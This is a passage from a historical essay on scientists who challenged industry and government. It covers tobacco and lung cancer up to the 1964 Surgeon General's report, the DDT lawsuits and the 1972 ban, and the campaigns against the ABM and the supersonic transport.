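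The companies could not keep the evidence secret, so they disputed what it meant. On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement titled "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that medical research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that there was no proof cigarettes were among them, and that they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also promised to pay for research into the question.

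This became the work of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which manufacturers, growers and warehousemen set up that year. Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist, was its scientific director. Nine scientists who kept their university or hospital posts advised it on grants. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) put the grants over six years at about $3.5 million. He told his audience, a county cancer association, that the advisers had to consider "all possible suspect factors" in lung cancer.

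The committee funded real scientists, and some of their work was useful, so the grants alone do not prove bad faith. But the companies only needed the question to stay open, and honest research into other possible causes could help keep it open indefinitely. *Blowing Smoke*, an exhibition on the period by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes the arrangement as a strategy of paying for "endless research, not action". Better evidence of what the companies privately believed came out in lawsuits decades later.

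Alan Blum, a physician and historian of tobacco, says in an interview for the Cancer History Project (2024) that in the 1950s Burney gave the tobacco companies an early copy of a statement blaming smoking for lung cancer, as a courtesy, and that they released an attack on it at the same time as the statement came out. The medical profession also gave Burney little support. When he published his 1959 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the journal's editor promptly wrote an editorial criticising him for taking so strong a stand. Blum says that two-thirds of doctors smoked and that newspapers across the country reported the editorial.

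### A panel that the industry could veto

By then official bodies in several countries had accepted the link. Burney had said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but the government had done little. In June 1961 four private health organisations, including the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, wrote to President Kennedy asking for a national commission. Donald Shopland, who worked on the committee's staff as a teenager, told the Cancer History Project that an official drafted a refusal on the grounds that Kennedy had promised to cut the number of commissions.

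Outside pressure revived the idea. In early 1962 the Royal College of Physicians of London, an independent professional body, reported that cigarettes caused lung cancer and bronchitis. When a reporter asked President Kennedy at a press conference what his administration planned to do, he put off answering. On 7 June Luther Terry, Burney's successor as Surgeon General, announced that he would appoint a committee of experts.

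Terry let interested parties, including the tobacco industry, help choose the committee. That July he met representatives of medical societies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. They listed more than 150 scientists and doctors. The U.S. Public Health Service recorded that any organisation could strike any name without giving a reason, and that the group took particular care to remove everyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry then picked ten people from the remaining names.

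The industry could reject any member of the panel, but according to Shopland, the official who vetted the members said that it had not rejected anyone. Several members smoked. The companies therefore had little ground for calling the panel biased.

The procedure also kept out nearly everyone who knew the subject well, including the researchers who had done the main studies. Shopland recalled that the members spent their first two meetings working out how to approach some 7,000 studies. They made up for their inexperience by consulting 155 outside experts. Doll, Hammond, Cornfield, Berkson and Little all helped.

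The final text nearly included Fisher's idea. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, was in charge of the cancer chapter, and Shopland thought his version put too much weight on genetic and constitutional factors. In late summer 1963 the epidemiologist Leonard Schuman took thirty days off work to rewrite the chapter around the studies of smokers.

The committee stated that statistics alone cannot prove a cause. It judged each association by five criteria: whether different studies agreed, how strong the association was, how specific it was to one disease, whether the exposure came before the disease, and whether the association fit existing scientific knowledge. It combined seven prospective studies of 1,123,000 men, 37,391 of whom had died. Among the cigarette smokers, 1,833 had died of lung cancer, 10.8 times the roughly 170 deaths expected at non-smokers' rates.

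The U.S. Public Health Service published the committee's conclusions on 11 January 1964. The committee found that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men and was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis in the United States. The more limited data on women also pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. The committee found no evidence that genes had played an appreciable part in the rise of lung cancer. The relative risk for coronary heart disease was only 1.7, and the committee called a causal role unproven but thought it prudent to assume one. Heart disease is so common, however, that it accounted for 45 per cent of the smokers' excess deaths, compared with 16 per cent for lung cancer.

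The committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, following the World Health Organization's definitions at the time. Later Surgeons General reversed that conclusion.

Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44 per cent in 1958 to 78 per cent in 1968. Terry's report probably contributed to the rise, but the polls are ten years apart and cannot separate its effect from everything else people heard about smoking in between.

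Any one research team probably made little difference. Several groups published similar findings in 1950 alone, so the link would have come out without Doll and Hill, perhaps a little later. But without any independent researchers, the public would have had to rely on studies that the industry paid for. The health charities' influence is easier to trace. They asked for a commission when the government had no plan to appoint one, although it took the British report and a reporter's question to get an answer.

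Strong evidence had not been enough to reduce smoking. As the studies accumulated, American consumption rose from 3,322 cigarettes per person aged 15 and over in 1950 to a peak of 3,986 in 1961. The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" without specifying any, because Terry and the organisations at the July meeting had left remedies for a second phase. Congress acted first, requiring a health warning on every packet in 1965.

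## Pesticide critics, the DDT ban and the first environmental law groups, 1962 to 1972

The researchers who studied smokers had strong evidence but no forum where they could make officials act on it. The biologists who opposed the insecticide DDT took their evidence to courts and public hearings. They lost several of the cases they brought from 1966 on, but by the end of 1972 the United States had banned nearly every use of DDT.

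Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody noticed that it killed insects until 1939. In the Second World War it protected troops and civilians from typhus and malaria. After the war, farmers, foresters and town councils began using it because it was cheap and one spraying lasted a long time. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds of it in the thirty years before the ban.

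### How DDT builds up in birds

DDT breaks down slowly. Charles Wurster, a biologist who became one of its leading opponents, put its half-life at ten years or more, so at least half of any amount sprayed would remain a decade later. It hardly dissolves in water, but it clings to small particles, which wind, rain and rivers carry far from the sprayed field. Animals that swallow it excrete only part of it and store the rest in their fat.

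DDT becomes more concentrated at each step up a food chain. Suppose a small fish eats ten times its own weight in plankton and keeps half the DDT in its food. The DDT in its body will be five times as concentrated as in the plankton. If a larger fish eats small fish, and an osprey eats larger fish, with the same fivefold increase at each step, the DDT in the osprey will be 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times as concentrated as in the plankton. Real ratios vary widely, but this multiplication explains why birds of prey suffered so badly.

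Large doses of DDT attack a bird's nerves. In 1963, when Wurster was at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, a student brought him a robin in convulsions. The town was spraying its elms with DDT to control Dutch elm disease. Wurster and three colleagues showed that the spraying was killing many birds, and the town stopped. Ospreys instead laid eggs that broke in the nest, and their numbers around Long Island fell by 80 to 90 per cent.

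The Environmental Defense Fund's *Remembering pioneer Charles Wurster* includes a 2015 interview in which Wurster describes the evidence linking the broken eggs to DDT. A researcher in England measured peregrine falcon eggshells in museum collections. Their thickness had stayed constant from 1900 until 1947 and then dropped by 18 per cent. DDT had come into worldwide use in 1946. The timing suggested a link, but many other things had changed after the war. Researchers at a wildlife centre in Maryland then fed captive kestrels, which are small falcons, about as much DDT as wild birds were getting. Within one generation, their eggshells were 15 per cent thinner than those of kestrels on clean food.

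Wurster was a campaigner recalling these figures decades later. But the two kinds of evidence made up for each other's weaknesses. The museum shells came from wild birds, and the experiment ruled out other changes since the war as the cause. Researchers could not have run a similar experiment on smokers.

### What *Silent Spring* added

Rachel Carson was a biologist who had spent sixteen years at the US Fish and Wildlife Service and written bestselling books about the sea. In 1945, after editing her colleagues' reports on DDT, she offered *Reader's Digest* an article about its effects, and the magazine turned her down. *Silent Spring* came out in 1962, first in instalments in the *New Yorker* and then as a book.

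Much of the research in *Silent Spring* was already years old when the book came out. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) quotes a *Consumer Reports* review that found "little that was new" in it, because the critical material already existed in pamphlets, survey reports and technical speeches. The public was also ready to listen. In 1957 the Department of Agriculture had begun huge spraying campaigns against fire ants and gypsy moths, which brought protests over dead fish and birds. In 1959 shoppers boycotted cranberries after news of a cancer-causing weedkiller on the crop. Carson pulled the scattered findings into one account that ordinary readers could follow. She also argued that people were exposing their neighbours to poisons without their consent or even their knowledge.

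Carson objected to the indiscriminate use of pesticides by people who did not understand the hazards, but she did not ask for a ban. "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used," she wrote. According to Distillations' *Loud and Clear*, she favoured methods such as releasing sterilised insects, together with a sparing use of chemicals. Mart thinks this moderation won Carson a hearing but also made her easier to accommodate. American farmers lost DDT and a few other chemicals, but their total pesticide use had doubled by 1994.

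The chemical industry fought Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. According to Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, one manufacturer threatened her publisher with a libel suit, and a trade association spent $25,000 on a publicity campaign. An industry chemist used the Audubon Society's Christmas bird counts to argue that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 per cent in two decades. Scientists quickly refuted the argument when it appeared in a scientific journal in 1964.

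Carson had allies in government. *Environmental Controversies, News Media, and the State* (Gunter, 1994) examined the *New York Times*' coverage from mid-1962 to 1964 and found that the statements and actions of federal agencies and officials largely reinforced her concerns. President Kennedy's science advisers reviewed pesticides in 1963 and recommended phasing out DDT. Three more official committees had recommended the same by the end of 1969, but none of these recommendations was binding.

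### The Long Island suit and the founding of the Environmental Defense Fund

A group of Long Island property owners had already sued in 1957 to stop the government from spraying their land with DDT against gypsy moths. They lost, and Bruchhausen (1958) notes in *Murphy v. Benson* that another judge had refused to halt the spraying while the case went on.

In April 1966 Carol Yannacone sued Suffolk County, which was spraying Long Island's salt marshes with DDT to kill mosquitoes. Her husband Victor was her lawyer. Wurster, who had moved to the State University of New York at Stony Brook, joined other local scientists in collecting research papers and writing affidavits. On 15 August a judge ordered the county to stop using DDT until the court decided the case. Opponents had spent ten years writing to newspapers and congressmen without stopping the spraying.

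They lost the case itself. In *Yannacone v. Dennison*, Stanislaw (1967) accepted that DDT was steadily reducing the county's wildlife, which the county had partly admitted. Wurster later remembered that the judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. In the opinion, however, Stanislaw's reason was that choosing between pesticides was a job for legislators, and that a court could not weigh the good and bad effects of a policy the law allowed.

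The county did not go back to DDT, and New York State banned it in 1971. The temporary order had shown that the county could manage without it. The Washington Post (2023) reports that the head of the mosquito commission once ate DDT in public to show that it was safe, but the trial forced DDT's defenders to testify under cross-examination. In December 1966 James Dewey, who coordinated the pesticide programmes at Cornell University's agricultural college, admitted under oath that there had been a recommendation in 1957 against using DDT on gypsy moths. Yannacone (1967), in *Using Courts of Equity to Protect Our Environment*, complained that the recommendation had stayed in a Cornell filing cabinet for nearly ten years. The property owners could have used it in the earlier suit.

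In his speech to the National Audubon Society's convention, Yannacone urged the audience to set up a fund for more such lawsuits. A week later, on 6 October 1967, he, Wurster and eight others signed the papers that created the Environmental Defense Fund. It had no office, staff or members. In a prospectus from about 1970, quoted in Stony Brook University's *Environmental Defense Fund Archive*, the group said that scientific knowledge had far more influence as courtroom testimony than in journals or advisory panels.

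### Michigan and Wisconsin

The group's first cases were in Michigan, where the state's agriculture department planned to treat about 3,000 acres with dieldrin, an insecticide related to DDT, to eradicate Japanese beetles. H. Lewis Batts, one of the group's founders, wanted to stop the treatment. The group sued the department and nine cities that were spraying their elms with DDT. The court separated the two claims. The cities agreed to stop using DDT, but the department would not give up dieldrin. The Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Director of Agriculture Department* (1967) records the department's judgement that the crops needed the treatment. According to the group, the suit delayed the work for months and the department ended up using less dieldrin.

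The critics found a better forum in Wisconsin, where state law let citizens ask the Department of Natural Resources for a formal ruling on whether a substance was polluting the water. *Lessons from the Historic Banning of DDT* (Small, 2018) describes how Lorrie Otto, who lived near Milwaukee, took a basket of dead robins to her village's officials, who asked whether she wanted birds or trees. She and other residents also failed to get a ban through the state legislature. She then flew to New York and persuaded Yannacone and the scientists to come. A local business leader, Frederick Ott, raised money for the experts' expenses, and volunteers put them up in their homes.

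Testimony began on 2 December 1968 and continued for six months. A federal biologist described experiments in which trout that ate low doses of DDT produced eggs and young that were more likely to die. He also said DDT was the most probable cause of death for a million young salmon in Michigan hatcheries. The *Capital Times*, a Madison newspaper, covered the hearing closely. Before the hearing produced a ruling, Wisconsin's agriculture department and the state university's entomologists stopped recommending DDT for elms, and scores of cities gave it up.

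The ruling came too late to affect DDT in Wisconsin. A state law banning DDT took effect on 12 March 1970, before the examiner found in May that DDT was polluting the state's waters and the department issued its formal ruling in October. When manufacturers challenged the ruling, Maloney (1971), in *Industry Task Force for DDT v. Department of Natural Resources of Wisconsin*, dismissed their case because they no longer had a legal business there to protect. The manufacturers had argued that the ruling made it harder for them to fight restrictions in other states, which is good evidence of its influence because it comes from the losing side.

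### Getting the federal government to decide

A company could not ship a pesticide across state lines without registering it with the Department of Agriculture. If a registered product seemed unsafe, the department could suspend it at once as an imminent hazard, or it could issue a notice of cancellation. A notice gave the manufacturer the right to a scientific committee and a public hearing, which could easily take more than a year, and the product could stay on the market in the meantime.

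On 31 October 1969 the Environmental Defense Fund and several allies petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, to issue cancellation notices for every product containing DDT and to suspend the products' registrations. Hardin issued notices for four uses, asked for comments on the rest and took no action on suspension. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) dismisses the four uses as insignificant, although one of them was the spraying of shade trees, which had killed many robins. The group sued. In a letter to scientists in February 1970, the Environmental Defense Fund (1970) explained that it had also asked for comments on DDT to be sent to the department's pesticide regulation division, because the lawsuit might fail and it did not want the comments to come mainly from manufacturers.

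Hardin's lawyers argued that only companies with registrations could challenge him, and that he had not yet decided anything a court could review. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1970). Congress had considered limiting appeals to the companies and had refused. The judges held that people who absorb pesticide residues, "however unwillingly", were consumers with a right to complain, and that an environmental group could represent them. They also held that if doing nothing has the same effect as a refusal, a court can treat it as one. They told Hardin to decide and give his reasons.

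Hardin said that large doses of DDT had caused cancer in test animals, that its effect on people in small doses was unknown, and that it poisoned certain birds, bees and fish. He wanted to reduce its use gradually while studies continued. Bazelon (1971), in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, held that any "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety obliged the government to issue cancellation notices, after which the manufacturer had to prove the product safe. Because Hardin had conceded such a question in giving his reasons, the court could order the notices without deciding whether DDT was dangerous.

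By then responsibility for pesticides had passed to the new Environmental Protection Agency. Its head, William Ruckelshaus, issued the notices in January 1971 but refused to suspend DDT in the meantime. The court told him to reconsider, and he refused again. Montrose Chemical, the only remaining American manufacturer of DDT, asked for a scientific committee, but the committee confirmed the hazards and recommended suspending DDT or cutting its use quickly.

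The hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972. The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection* (1973) records 125 witnesses, 365 exhibits and more than 9,000 pages of transcript. The examiner, Edmund Sweeney, sided with the manufacturers and recommended keeping nearly all the registrations. After written briefs and oral argument, Ruckelshaus overruled him on 14 June 1972. He found that DDT persisted, spread and built up in food chains, and that farmers had less harmful substitutes. He ended almost all remaining uses, effective 31 December.

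Supporters of DDT have attacked this decision ever since. Easter's *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* answers one common charge, that Ruckelshaus wilfully disregarded the findings of his own examiner, Sweeney. Sweeney's role was to recommend a decision to Ruckelshaus, who had the authority to make it. Both the manufacturers and the Environmental Defense Fund appealed, and in December 1973 the court upheld the order. The judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported Ruckelshaus, and according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, they thought the facts might also have supported the opposite decision.

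### How much the lawsuits changed

Most of the decline in DDT use came before the ban. According to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972), use in the United States fell from a peak of nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971. The agency attributed the decline to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. Federal foresters and pest-control officials had started to cut back in the late 1950s, before *Silent Spring*. The lawsuits cannot have caused any of the decline before 1966, and they were one of several causes of the rest.

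The lawsuits had their clearest effect on the last uses of DDT, mainly on cotton. Hardin intended to keep studying DDT, but the court made the government begin proceedings to cancel every remaining registration. According to the agency's own history, it issued the 1971 cancellation notices under a court order following the group's suit. This is the kind of documented change in officials' plans that Amenta and colleagues ask for. Without the suits, a ban on cotton spraying would probably have come later, and perhaps only when DDT had stopped working.

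Sending a question back to a reluctant agency helped the critics even when the answer stayed the same, as it did when Ruckelshaus answered twice on suspension. Each time an agency had to explain itself, it gave them something to use in the next round. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective* counts only half a dozen scientists among the campaign's organisers, supported by more than a hundred expert witnesses. Sometimes the threat of a trial was enough. *Escalating the DDT Issue with More Court Cases* describes how the group and two allies sued in June 1970 over DDT in the waste water of an Olin company plant, and the company gave in after three days.

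Other lawyers adopted the method. The Natural Resources Defense Council began in New York in 1970 with a Ford Foundation grant. Its founders included lawyers who had fought a power plant on the Hudson River and recent graduates of Yale Law School. *Courting Disaster*, an essay on environmental justice and the courts, treats the two organisations as a single model of how to use lawsuits, although the Council did not petition over DDT.

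The birds recovered after the ban. Environmental Defense Fund's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* (1997) reports a tenfold increase in bald eagles, though legal protection of the eagles themselves must also have helped. The ban also led many farmers to switch to organophosphates, which break down faster but are much more poisonous to the people who handle them, and the government had to set up a programme to teach their safe use.

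### Did the ban cause malaria deaths?

In 1971 the chemist Thomas Jukes warned that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and lead to deaths. Later versions of the charge were much stronger. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) declares that the ban killed more people than Hitler. In 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, claims spread across the internet that she had indirectly killed millions of Africans.

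The 1972 order applied only within the United States and exempted public health uses and exports, so it did not stop anyone from fighting malaria with DDT. Exports had already halved before the ban took effect, from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972. The 2001 Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT worldwide but lets countries make and use it against disease-carrying insects, following World Health Organization guidance.

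The campaign against malaria was also in trouble before the ban. The World Health Organization launched a global eradication programme in 1955, largely left out tropical Africa, and gave up the goal in 1969. One problem was resistance, which develops because a few mosquitoes survive DDT and breed. Heavy spraying of crops speeds this up without protecting anybody from malaria, so a ban on farm use helps to keep DDT effective for disease control. DDT still worked against malaria in some places after the early 1970s, and in 2006 the World Health Organization publicly backed spraying it on the inside walls of houses. The Environment & Society Portal goes too far when it says that mosquitoes were becoming resistant everywhere by the early 1970s and that the organisation stopped using DDT against malaria.

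Jukes's original warning about prejudice is harder to dismiss. The Environmental Defense Fund appealed against the public health exemption in the 1972 order, although Bazelon had written that disease control deserved more weight than crops. The court rejected the appeal. In the late 1990s some environmental groups, including WWF, wanted the Stockholm treaty to set a date for ending all use of DDT, and malaria researchers had to campaign to keep an exemption for public health. DDT's bad reputation may also have made aid donors reluctant to pay for indoor spraying in places where it would have saved lives. Nobody has a reliable count of such deaths, and what the 1972 order did doesn't support the figure of millions.

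## Scientists against missile defence and the supersonic transport, 1967 to 1971

While biologists fought DDT in courts and hearings, physicists were fighting in Congress against an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, and a supersonic airliner. Both were expensive federal projects, and Congress had to keep voting money for them, so critics who lost one year could try again the next.

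### The technical case against Sentinel

For ten years the government's own scientists had privately helped to stop missile defence. The Army wanted to deploy a system called Nike-Zeus in 1959, but President Eisenhower turned it down. Kennedy's science advisers later persuaded him that the technology was still inadequate. Nike-Zeus would have cost about $14 billion, and Cyrus Vance, a former Pentagon official, later said it would have needed replacing almost before it was working.

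The advisers lost this influence when missile defence became an election issue. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and powerful congressional committees called for a system, and Richard Nixon threatened to use the matter against the Democrats in 1968. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, brought past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All but one, the serving research director John Foster, advised against deployment. Johnson went ahead, and on 18 September McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" system that would stop the few missiles China might have in the 1970s. He argued in the same speech that a heavier system, aimed at Soviet missiles, would only make the Soviet Union build more of them.

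Sentinel's long-range interceptor, the Spartan, carried a hydrogen bomb that would explode above the atmosphere and destroy incoming warheads with X-rays. A smaller missile, the Sprint, would intercept warheads that got past the Spartan and re-entered the atmosphere.

In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* why missile defence would probably fail. Both had seen secret material as government advisers, but they argued from unclassified information, so any physicist could check their reasoning.

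They pointed out that an attacker could use decoys. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow things down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the attacker puts the warhead inside one balloon and releases many empty ones, radar cannot distinguish the balloon that holds the warhead. On the way down, air slows the empty balloons more than the warhead, but by the time this separates them, only a Sprint can intercept the warhead, and each Sprint battery protects a small area.

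An attacker could also blind the radar. A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from atoms in the air, and these free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. Radioactive debris from the bomb keeps freeing more electrons. The attacker could therefore explode one warhead early and send others behind it. The defender's own interceptors could cause the same blackout.

Balloons are light and cheap, but the defender needs another interceptor for every object that might be a warhead. Bethe and Garwin expected Chinese engineers to allow for Sentinel in their designs from the start, and to do so "without intensive testing or tremendous sacrifice in payload". Supporters of Sentinel assumed that China's first missiles would be cruder than that. China did not test a missile over an intercontinental distance until 1980, so Sentinel would have faced no Chinese attack for most of the 1970s.

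### Warheads near the suburbs

Most people ignored arguments about decoys but took notice when the Army began looking for interceptor sites. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) describes how a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory tipped off the Chicago press about a possible site in Westchester, Illinois. It was one of five sites in the Chicago area where Army engineers were making test borings. Scientists and residents also campaigned against sites near Seattle and Boston.

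Congressman Sidney Yates, whose constituents were telephoning him every day, took up their case in January 1969. The Army planned to put Chicago's Spartan missiles 25 miles from the city limits. At a briefing recorded in the House Appropriations Committee's *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), Yates reported that an Army expert had conceded that the missiles would protect the city just as well from a disused air base in Wisconsin. General Alfred Starbird, who managed Sentinel, had said that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen. Yates compared this with the Pentagon's own leaflet, where the likelihood was given as "essentially nil", and with a government handbook, according to which there was always a possibility.

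Yates also asked about a bomb that had fallen near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in an aircraft accident. The physicist Ralph Lapp had written that five of its six safety devices had been triggered. The Air Force sent Yates an answer, but censors removed it from the printed record. In a memo written later in 1969 and released in 2013, a government engineer concluded that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro.

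Even so, von Hippel and Primack concede that most experts considered accidental explosions a minor issue. The argument that roused the public therefore differed from the one that had convinced the physicists. The Army could also answer it easily by moving the missiles away from cities. When the chairman asked Yates whether he would support Sentinel if the Army did so, Yates said he would be "much more inclined" to, though he still thought it premature. Time's *The ABM* reported angry meetings near possible sites, where people also feared that the missiles would make their town a target.

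In February 1969 Melvin Laird, the new defence secretary, halted construction at Reading, a Boston suburb. Reading was the first of 14 planned sites, according to *Sentinel*, a Harvard Crimson editorial published that month.

### Safeguard and the tied vote

On 14 March Nixon, now president, announced a revised plan called Safeguard. It used much the same equipment but moved it away from the cities, mainly to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack. This was easier than protecting a city, because the defence could let many warheads through and still save enough missiles for retaliation. But Safeguard depended on a few large radars, which were much easier to destroy than the silos.

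Nixon's change satisfied many suburbs but did not end the argument. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opposing witnesses. Senator J. William Fulbright set up a Foreign Relations subcommittee that did, and several former presidential science advisers testified in March 1969. The Federation of American Scientists, under its director Jeremy Stone, also pressed the Armed Services committees to hear both sides and supplied technical witnesses.

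On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, though the tie alone would have defeated it. Safeguard's opponents lost again in 1970, when the government asked for more sites. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The United States completed only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976, months after it became fully operational.

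### Booms, noise and the airliner's weight

The supersonic transport, or SST, had started as an answer to Concorde, which Britain and France were building together. When President Kennedy committed the government to it in 1963, he named three dangers that might justify stopping: technical problems, poor economics and public disturbance from sonic booms (Primack and von Hippel, 1974, *The Supersonic Transport*).

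An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom along its whole route. Kennedy's plan limited the extra air pressure from the boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot in level flight. Boeing won the contract with a wing that could swing backwards in flight, but the mechanism was too heavy. The government accepted a larger aircraft instead, though it would make a louder boom. An unnamed official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The aircraft's weight grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom grew to 2 pounds per square foot in level flight and 3.5 during acceleration.

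The government already knew how people reacted to weaker booms. In 1964 it had exposed Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people complained, and the government paid $218,000 for broken glass and plaster.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the damage from regular flights. In the test, about 300,000 people heard eight booms a day for 150 days, which makes 360 million exposures and about $600 in damage per million. If 400 airliners each flew 10,000 supersonic miles a day over land, with booms heard along a path 50 miles wide and 60 people living on each square mile, there would be 12 billion exposures a day, or about 4.4 trillion a year. The annual damage would be about $2.6 billion. This is too high for a real fleet because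 many flights would have been over the sea, though the airliner's booms would have been stronger than those in the test.

A 1968 report by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences led to the headline "Sonic Boom Damage Called 'Very Small'". The committee had meant that one boom was unlikely to damage one particular building. Von Hippel and Primack write that Academy members petitioned for a correction, which appeared only in the Academy's newsletter.

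William Shurcliff, the physicist who made sonic booms a public issue, helped run an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He had read an article by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert who had been criticising supersonic airliners for years. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms* reported 1,250 members in 39 states after six months, and membership later reached about 4,000. Shurcliff worked in his spare time, using public information. He sent about 200 newspapers press releases and "bang zone" maps showing where people would hear the booms.

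In September 1969 Nixon decided to continue the project, but his transport secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. A formal ban on civil supersonic flight over land followed a few years later. Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff the most credit for this.

The promise did not address noise at airports. The government had chosen a General Electric engine over a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney. Garwin told Congress that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. He was comparing 125 decibels with the 108 allowed for ordinary jets. Decibels are logarithmic, so a difference of 17 means about 50 times the sound power. But people judge a sound to be about twice as noisy for every 10-decibel increase, so the SST would have seemed about three times as noisy as one jumbo jet. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists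 gave every senator maps showing engine noise covering most or all of several metropolitan areas, including Seattle, where Boeing was based.

### The ozone argument

In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of the President's Council on Environmental Quality, broke with the administration and told a congressional committee that 500 supersonic airliners could, over some years, raise the amount of water in the part of the stratosphere where they flew by 50 to 100 per cent. The extra water might warm the Earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Train called for a thorough study before any country built a large fleet. A Senate aide said that his testimony made people take seriously a danger they had dismissed as a scare story.

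In August 1971, five months after Congress ended the project, the chemist Harold Johnston argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a much greater threat to ozone than water vapour, which had been mistaken for the main threat. Nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide. The nitrogen dioxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen and nitric oxide again, so one molecule of nitric oxide can destroy many molecules of ozone. Johnston calculated that a full fleet might cut the ozone shield by about half.

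Later estimates of the ozone loss were much lower. In the late 1970s, new measurements of reaction rates reduced the predicted loss so much that some models showed a slight gain, and further corrections in the 1980s turned that gain back into a loss. Train's request for research was reasonable, since nobody in 1970 could have said how large the effect would be or what would mainly cause it. But Johnston's figure came too late to influence the votes.

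### How officials used their advisers

Nixon had ordered two reviews of the SST early in 1969. In the first, a committee of senior officials doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets, and its environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic booms intolerable. In the second, outside experts led by Garwin recommended ending government support. The White House kept both reports secret. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* tells how Representative Henry Reuss got the first report released and called it a "resounding nonendorsement". Garwin's report stayed secret until after Congress had cancelled the project.

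William Magruder, who directed the supersonic transport project, told Congress there was no evidence that the aircraft would significantly harm the environment. He called this the considered opinion of the scientists who had advised the government. In March 1969 Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had privately recommended against subsidising the aircraft. After Nixon decided to continue, DuBridge wrote that he now shared the President's faith that industry would solve the problems.

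Officials misused advice on missile defence in much the same way. In March 1969 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outsider he had talked to while reviewing the system. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he had met Packard by chance at an airport, that they had talked for about half an hour, and that he thought deployment unwise.

The next year John Foster told the senators that a committee of scientists, which included opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would do the job the Defense Department wanted. Two committee members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to say that they had not endorsed Foster's case. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle. When the Pentagon released the report, it showed that the committee thought a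 more cost-effective defence of the silos was possible and had reached no consensus about China.

Almost all of the President's Science Advisory Committee opposed Safeguard, but the government asked the members to keep their views to themselves. Officials could then imply that members who stayed silent agreed with them. Garwin found a way to speak without revealing confidential material. He compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, and said he could advise both Congress and the President as long as he did not pass on what one client had told him. He used public sources in his testimony on the SST.

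Publishing secret advice was not enough by itself. Reuss obtained the first SST review before Congress voted on the project in late 1969, but it hardly changed the result. Garwin and others had more effect in 1970, when they could answer questions in person and refute officials' claims, and when environmental groups were making the SST an election issue.

In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America criticised several scientists for their testimony against Safeguard. Von Hippel and Primack, who plainly sympathised with the scientists, replied that the society had based a sweeping condemnation on one narrow technical dispute. The White House's response did more lasting damage. Bridger writes that Nixon dismantled the presidential science advisory system after a handful of advisers publicly opposed him on missile defence and the SST.

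### Why Congress changed its mind

The scientists were lucky in their timing. The Vietnam War had made people distrust what the military told them, and cost overruns on new weapons had made Congress less willing to pay for more. Campus unrest also led to the founding of the Union of Concerned Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. Bethe and Garwin had published a good argument in 1968, but Congress still funded Sentinel that year.

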